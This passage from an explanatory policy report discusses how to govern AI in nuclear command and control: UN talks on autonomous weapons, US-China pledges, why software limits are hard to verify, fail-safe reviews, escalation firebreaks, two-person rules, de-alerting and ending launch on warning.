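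Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly countries negotiate binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted to regulate weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. The talks ended in November 2026 with a pledge to discuss possible rules for up to two more years, after opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Rules from these talks would not have settled the nuclear question, because they would cover only conventional weapons, as the Future of Life Institute points out.

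### Talks between the United States and China

The promise by Biden and Xi is the main evidence that nuclear rivals can agree on anything about AI in nuclear command and control. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to declare that people, not AI, would decide on nuclear use. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* quotes an analyst who thought that China already agreed but might be reluctant to say so, because the United States would not promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China affirmed the principle six months later, without that promise from the United States. The agreement was possible partly because neither side had to remove any software or show the other anything.

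In September 2026 Kimball urged Donald Trump and Xi to use their coming summit in Washington to start talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. According to Axios, the summit led to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "super intelligence" dialogue, with another exchange due by November. No result on nuclear command seems to have become public since then. The incident channel could still help in a crisis caused by an uncontrolled AI. An American president could use it to tell China quickly that nobody in the government had ordered an attack, though China might not believe it.

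### Why inspectors could not check a ban

Treaties on nuclear missiles worked because missiles are large, expensive and few. States can count silos by satellite, and inspectors can look inside some of them. But software is easy to copy, change and hide. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no way to verify that humans control other states' nuclear weapons, and checking for AI in support roles would be even harder.

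Suppose China let American inspectors into a missile-warning centre to look for trained models. The inspectors would have to examine every computer, confirm that the code they were shown was the code in use, work out whether any of it was produced by training on data, and make sure nobody changed it after they left. They would also learn how the system recognised missiles, and so how to fool it. No government, including the American one, is likely to show a rival that.

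Cryptography solves a small part of the problem. A computer can calculate a short string of characters, called a hash, that identifies a file like a fingerprint. A government could give its rival the hash of its warning software without revealing the software. If inspectors calculated the same hash a year later, they would know the file had not changed. They still wouldn't know whether it contained a trained model, or whether the warning centre used another file on another computer.

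Spot checks also work much less well for software than for missiles. A country gains little by cheating on one missile, so a violation that matters is usually large enough to find. If a country has put forbidden warheads on 50 of its 200 launchers, inspectors who examine 20 at random have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But a single program in the right place could matter a great deal. If one of 200 command systems contains a forbidden model, inspectors who examine 20 at random have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, even if they would recognise it on sight.

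In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former American nuclear planner writes that arms control nobody can verify "is theater". He wants treaties to limit observable behaviour, computing power, military deployments and certain missions, instead of inspecting every line of code. He suggests banning both autonomous authorisation of strategic attacks and AI-directed strikes on an enemy's nuclear command and warning systems. Limits on computing power might work for the largest models, because they need data centres that satellites can see. They would not stop engineers from training a warning classifier on a few ordinary machines. A ban on certain missions would also be hard to enforce if the mission is carried out on a computer in a bunker.

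An unverifiable promise can still hold if each side has its own reasons to keep it. Most leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves, so a promise not to delegate it needs little checking, unless it comes from a government that fears a strike on its leadership. A promise to keep AI out of early warning needs more checking, because commanders think the software would help them and may suspect that their rivals already have it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin predicts that states won't agree to limits they can't verify, which is therefore more convincing for support roles than for launch. A country could still ban AI in its own support roles and have its own auditors check. It would get the safety benefits but no assurance about other countries.

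### Reviews and firebreaks

Su, Wan and colleagues at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, set out three ways forward in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025): raising awareness of the risks, agreeing on principles and standards, and addressing capabilities and actions. Several practical proposals would need little or no inspection by rivals.

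A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of how a country's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues for updating these reviews. She thinks AI may undermine three assumptions behind past reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She wants governments to find out where they are using AI, including in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. Reviewers who did this could find the trained filter in the radar and apply the failure test to systems that foreigners will never see.

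A review whose findings stayed secret would not reassure a rival, and a government could ignore findings it disliked. Reviews would also be hard to staff, because few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations. Kimball would go further and require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Each government would still control the content of its reports.

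Kimball also wants the nuclear powers to hold technical talks on firebreaks, his proposed automated barriers to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with his association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to produce a list of specific options.

One firebreak might require planning software for a conventional war to check each proposed target against a list of places connected with the enemy's nuclear forces, and to block any strike on a listed place until a senior officer approves it. Another might remove an AI agent's permission to change network settings whenever nuclear forces go on higher alert. A country could install both without telling anyone, though it would gain more if its rivals installed them too.

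The target check would fail if the list was incomplete or the software mistook a missile launcher for a fuel truck. Mobile launchers also move, so any list of their positions would soon be out of date. A firebreak stops only the automated step. Kimball says that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. If a government orders such a strike knowingly, a firebreak will not prevent it. It also would not help a president who had already believed a false assessment.

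### More people and more time

Stefan Torges, writing for the research organisation Forethought, compares two-person rules with other nuclear safeguards in *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026). Some of these other safeguards ensure that forces obey only genuine orders, and some limit the damage one compromised part of the system can do. Commanders welcome both kinds because they protect their own control, but they often resist being constrained by rules that require someone else's agreement. That may help explain why the American two-person rule binds missile crews but not the president.

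Congress could extend the rule by requiring one of several designated officials to confirm any launch order. The usual objection is that nobody might be available in time. If any of three officials could confirm the order, and each had an independent one-in-five chance of being out of reach, at least one would be available 99.2 per cent of the time. But an attack on Washington could put all three out of reach at once, so the rule would weaken the guarantee of retaliation in the very case that worries supporters of a dead hand. A law could require confirmation only for a first strike, but a president who believed a false warning would think the order was retaliation and would not seek confirmation.

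As with warning sensors, a second person adds little protection if both people rely on the same software. The official confirming the order would need an assessment from analysts who had not used that software.

Governments could also give everyone more time by lowering the readiness of their weapons, known as de-alerting. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India has sponsored a UN resolution on this since 1998. The Rome Declaration asks for something similar. If a country stored its warheads away from its missiles, refitting them would take hours or days, so an error in any kind of software could not cause a launch within minutes. Rivals could check this better than they could check code, because they might see the warheads being moved.

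De-alerting would help least once a crisis had begun. A frightened government would want to put its warheads back on their missiles, and its rival might see this as preparation for an attack and hurry to do the same. De-alerting is also difficult to apply to submarines at sea, which carry their missiles ready to fire. Exempting submarines would preserve each side's ability to retaliate but leave many weapons ready for use.

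Ending launch on warning would reduce the danger from errors in warning software more than any other measure here. Leaders would wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, so a false alarm alone could not lead to a launch. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to take concrete steps away from prompt retaliation. A large power with submarines at sea could still retaliate after waiting, but a country with a few vulnerable missiles might lose them all. For the large power, the change would remove much of the danger of AI in early warning, but also much of the benefit, because a few extra minutes would matter less.

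A promise to wait is as hard to verify as a promise about software, because a president with silo-based missiles on alert could still launch them on warning. Scrapping those missiles would make the promise believable, and satellites could confirm that they were gone, but this would be a much bigger step than changing a procedure. A government that had promised to wait could also still strike first if a forecast convinced it that the enemy was about to fire.

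A promise not to use nuclear weapons first is no substitute for ending launch on warning. India told the UN in October 2026 that it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement. A leader who launched because of a false alarm would break such an agreement while believing that the other side had already broken it.
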